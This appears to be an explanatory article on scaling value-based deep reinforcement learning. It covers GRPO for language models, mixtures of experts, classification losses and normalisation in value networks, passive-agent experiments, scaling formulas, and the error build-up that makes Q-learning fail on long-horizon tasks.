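|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 agent | Yes | Yes | It does not |
| DDPG | Yes | Yes | An actor network outputs one action |
| A3C | No, parallel games instead | No | The agent draws an action from a policy |
| SAC | Yes | Yes | The agent draws an action from a policy |
| QT-Opt | Yes | Yes | A random search finds a good action |

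### Why language models learn another way

A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. Its last layer already outputs one number per token, so the maximum over tokens is easy to compute. But the reward usually comes only when the answer is complete, and one-step targets would have to carry it back through hundreds or thousands of tokens. Treating the whole answer as a single action avoids this, but then the maximum is over all possible answers, and there are 10^500 of them at a length of 100 tokens.

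Policy-gradient methods need only a few sampled answers. GRPO, which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024, samples several answers to the same question and compares their rewards. Suppose two of eight answers to a maths problem are correct and earn a reward of 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer gets a score of (1 − 0.25)/0.43, or about 1.7, and each wrong one about −0.6. The update makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. GRPO needs no value network because it uses the group's mean reward in place of a critic's estimate.

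Seohong Park, a researcher at Berkeley, wrote in *Q-learning is not yet scalable* (2025) that variants of PPO and GRPO dominate reinforcement learning for language models. The section on these methods in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* opens with PPO, a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the policy, and DPO, which learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better and estimates no values. DQN learned to turn pixels into joystick moves. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026), four agents instead finished the game by writing 2,783 programs that controlled the players through a software library.

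A few groups have tried value-based methods on language. In 2022 Charlie Snell and colleagues trained action values for tokens on recorded text, then used them to adjust a language model's choices as it wrote. In 2024 Yifei Zhou and colleagues presented ArCHer, which learns values for whole messages in a conversation and uses them to train a policy that picks the tokens. On tasks with several rounds of conversation, ArCHer needed about a hundredth as many samples as earlier on-policy methods because it reuses old data, the traditional strength of Q-learning. Working with messages also shortens the problem, since a conversation contains far fewer messages than tokens.

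### Bigger networks, lower scores

Value networks often got worse as researchers made them larger, while language models improved steadily. Van Hasselt and colleagues had already found that larger networks made soft divergence more common under plain Q-learning. Obando-Ceron, Sokar and colleagues (2024), in *Mixtures of Experts Unlock Parameter Scaling for Deep RL*, widened the last hidden layer of Rainbow eightfold, and its score across 20 Atari games fell by about 40%.

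They got better results by replacing that layer with a mixture of experts, a set of parallel copies of the layer plus a small learned router that divides the input among them. The convolutional layers output a grid, and the program treats each position in it as a separate item. In the version that worked best, called a soft mixture, every expert receives its own weighted average of all the positions. Rainbow scored 20% higher with eight experts than with one. The soft mixture also helped DQN, and it still helped when the program made more updates per step of play.

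The gains do not seem to come mainly from extra size. When Obando-Ceron and colleagues made each of the eight experts an eighth as wide, so that the network had roughly as many weights as the original, Rainbow kept its gains. They credit the way the experts divide up the connections. The networks with experts also had fewer dormant units and features of higher rank, so the mixture may work partly by preserving plasticity. In separate work from 2024, some of the same researchers found that gradually removing most of a network's weights during training, starting with the smallest, also improved value-based agents. These results suggest that ordinary value networks use their weights badly.

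Another fix is to change the loss. *Stop Regressing* (2024) argues for training value networks as classifiers. The network outputs probabilities for a row of value ranges, and its estimate is the average over those ranges. Training turns each target into a narrow bell curve over the ranges. If the ranges are 0.4 wide and the curve has a standard deviation of 0.3, a target of 2.98 gives about 42% to the range from 2.6 to 3.0, 39% to the range from 3.0 to 3.4, and most of the rest to their neighbours. C51 has a similar output, but it learns how much the return varies, while this method learns only the average return.

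With a squared error, the gradient on the network's output grows in proportion to the distance between the estimate and the target. With the classification loss, the gradient on each output stays between −1 and 1 however wrong the estimate is. In the Atari tests, the classification loss without extra experts beat the squared error with any number of them. When both losses were used with a soft mixture of experts, classification was ahead by about 30%. It also handled larger networks better when a single actor-critic agent learned several versions of Asteroids.

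Normalisation helps too, if the weights do not grow too large. CrossQ, an actor-critic method, relies on batch normalisation and has no target network. Palenicek, Vogt and Peters (2025), in *Scaling Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning with Batch and Weight Normalization*, found that it became unstable on some tasks at five updates per step, and that its weights grew much faster than at one. In a normalised layer, doubling the weights leaves the output unchanged but halves the gradient, so learning slows as the weights grow. Palenicek and colleagues rescaled the weights of two layers to a fixed length after every update and restored the target network. Over 25 simulated control tasks, this agent at five updates per step was competitive with BRO, a strong agent that makes ten updates per step and periodically resets its whole network.

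### Learning from another agent's data

In 2021 Georg Ostrovski and Will Dabney of DeepMind and Pablo Samuel Castro of Google tested whether an agent learns as well from another agent's play as from its own. They trained pairs of Double DQN agents on Atari games. The two agents in each pair had the same design but different random starting weights. One played and learned as usual, while the other trained on exactly the same minibatches in the same order but never chose an action. The passive agent usually did far worse, so the data alone did not determine how well an agent learned.

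A passive agent cannot correct an overrated action by trying it. Its mistakes differ from those of the agent that is playing, and the data does not correct them. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute most of the problem to combining a function approximator with data whose distribution the agent cannot influence. This matters for scale because recordings are the easiest way to get a lot of experience, and an agent that learns only from recordings is always passive.

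Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*, used a passive network to test whether a large network helps because it fits its targets better or because it produces better targets. They trained the passive network only to match the main network's targets, on a task in which a simulated humanoid crawls. When the main network had layers of 512 units, a passive network four times as wide fitted new data only slightly better than a small one. When the main network's layers had 2,048 units, even small passive networks matched its targets well. Most of the benefit of size therefore came from better targets.

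### Predictable gains on a given task

Larger training runs are easier to justify if small ones predict how they will turn out. Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, looked for such a rule by varying the replay ratio, σ, on 12 simulated control tasks. They used three off-policy methods, including SAC. For a chosen target score, the amount of experience that an agent needs followed

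data ≈ D_min + ( β/σ )^α

D_min is the number of steps the task requires no matter how many updates the agent makes per step, and α and β are constants fitted from experiments. If D_min is 200,000 steps, β is 300,000 and α is 1, an agent that makes one update per step needs 500,000 steps and 500,000 updates. At four updates per step, it needs 275,000 steps, which is 45% fewer, but 1.1 million updates, which is 2.2 times as many.

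This works only if the other settings change too. The best batch size and learning rate both fell as the replay ratio rose, again along predictable curves. Rybkin and colleagues relate the smaller batches to overfitting and the smaller learning rates to plasticity loss. On one set of tasks, they fitted the curves at replay ratios from 1 to 8. The settings these curves predicted for a ratio of 0.5 beat the usual practice of tuning once and reusing the same values.

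They kept the network size fixed. Fu and colleagues then added it to the formula, varying the width from 256 to 4,096 units in networks with modern normalisation. With small networks, larger batches reduced the TD error on the training data but could raise it on held-out transitions. Large networks could use large batches without this harm. Averaged over four tasks, their formula's predictions of the data needed were off by 10% for settings used in the fit and by 18% for settings outside that range.

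The formula also shows how to divide a computing budget. Using all the extra computation for more updates took 26% more data than the best division, and using it all for a wider network took 11% more. Fu and colleagues suggest enlarging the network and raising the replay ratio mildly. The best division differs between tasks, though, and all of them involved simulated robots.

### Where long tasks cause trouble

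Park's essay uses a stricter definition of scaling, in which a method scales if more data and computation let it solve harder tasks with longer chains of decisions. He calls this depth, while learning more tasks of similar difficulty is only width. He argues that current Q-learning does not scale in depth, at least beyond about 100 meaningful decisions.

His reason is bootstrapping. A language model learning to predict the next word has the correct word as its target, whereas a one-step Q-learning target contains an estimate, and the errors in these estimates build up along the chain.

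Park, Frans and colleagues (2025), in *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, isolated the effect with a simple task called a combination lock. The agent moves along a row of states, and in each state one of two actions moves it forward while the other sends it back to the start. The correct action varies from state to state. The agent loses a point for every step until it reaches the end. The researchers compared ordinary DQN with a version whose targets contain 64 real rewards.

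With 4,096 states, information about the goal passes through about 4,100 successive estimates to reach the start under one-step targets, but only 64 under 64-step targets. If each estimate added an error of 0.01 in the same direction, the value at the start would be wrong by about 41 with one-step targets and 0.64 with 64-step targets. In the experiment, one-step DQN's performance dropped faster as the lock got longer. The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's values were much further from the true ones, and the gap widened with distance from the goal. Larger networks and lower learning rates helped little.

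The lock experiment also rules out the familiar explanation that untried actions can keep inflated values, because its recorded data covered every state and action evenly.

Park and colleagues then tried four much harder tasks, in which a simulated robot arm rearranges eight cubes or solves a puzzle with buttons, or a humanoid walks through a giant maze. They gave the agents fixed datasets of up to a billion transitions, a thousand times the usual size, and exact positions instead of images, to rule out vision as the obstacle. None of four standard methods, three of which learn values, solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. The same methods could solve versions with fewer objects.

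A network about 35 times larger, with 591 million weights and eight days of training, did better on some tasks but did not master them. Shortening the chains helped much more. Targets with several real rewards improved the results on many tasks with no change to the network. On the cubes, agents scored above zero only with a two-level policy, in which one part sets an intermediate goal and the other carries it out. Only SHARSA, the method that shortened both kinds of chain, made real progress on all four tasks, though it did not master them. Park and colleagues acknowledge that these techniques reduce the build-up of errors but do not remove it. Multi-step targets also assume that the recorded behaviour was close to optimal over short stretches.

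These results are compatible with the formulas of Rybkin and Fu, and Aviral Kumar and Sergey Levine are co-authors of all three papers. The formulas estimate how much data an agent needs to reach a given score, so they can't be fitted if no setting reaches that score. They can be accurate on tasks that Q-learning already handles without predicting that it will fail on a longer task.

Park notes that researchers almost never use discount factors above 0.999. Agent57 is a partial counterexample. It used factors up to 0.9999 and beat the human tester on the Atari game Skiing, but it needed 78 billion frames, so it is hard to say that it scaled well.

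Park also notes that the best-known successes of reinforcement learning did not depend on one-step Q-learning. DeepMind's board-game programs, AlphaGo and its successors, combined search with the actual results of games, and OpenAI's Dota 2 program used PPO. This is weaker evidence than the experiments, because those projects had simulators that could produce unlimited fresh games, which removes the main reason to reuse old data. A real robot cannot generate data this way, and Park remains optimistic that a better off-policy method would be valuable there.

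### Attempts to remove the obstacle

One alternative is to stop passing values back step by step. *RL without TD learning* (Park, 2025) proposes a divide-and-conquer method, which values a long path by combining the values of its two halves, and values each half in the same way. A path of 1,024 steps then needs ten rounds of combining instead of 1,024 successive updates, so there are far fewer points at which errors can build up.

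*Long-Horizon Q-Learning* (2026) keeps the usual one-step targets and adds a penalty based on recorded paths. The best possible value of an action cannot be lower than what a recorded path starting with that action achieved. Suppose a path earned 3 points after discounting and ended in a state whose discounted value is 3.6. The estimate at its start should then be at least 6.6. If the estimate is 5, the penalty pushes it up. If it is 8, the penalty does nothing, because a better path may exist. An ordinary multi-step target would lower that estimate to 6.6. The same inequality also limits how high the estimate at the end of the path can be. The method beat both one-step and multi-step targets on simulated walking and handling tasks, with little extra computation. Its results kept improving as the recorded stretches grew to 64 steps, the longest tested, but Park's hardest tasks run to more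 than 1,000.

The evidence for predictable scaling is clearer for policy-gradient methods, though only in a few environments. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, studied A2C, a version of A3C in which the parallel copies update together, on two games whose levels change from one attempt to the next. Raw scores rise unevenly with more training, so they compared pairs of agents on the same levels and converted the wins into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. In Craftax, a survival game, each tenfold increase in computation added about 224 Elo points, so an agent beat one with a tenth of its computation about 78% of the time. The best way to divide that increase was to use a network with about 2.7 times as much computation per frame and train it on 3.7 times as many frames.

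Settings chosen from small runs also worked in larger ones. In Craftax, the predicted batch size and learning rate scored 63.5 with ten times the computation used for the fit, compared with 64.8 for the best combination from a full search. Zheng and colleagues then trained an agent with a hundred times more computation than that, and it set a record of 54.0% on the Craftax benchmark. But the best network size did not grow steadily with computation, and at one stage of training a smaller network was better. The researchers link this to an agent's tendency to get stuck on one part of a task before it learns the next, and they doubt that every environment has a scaling law.
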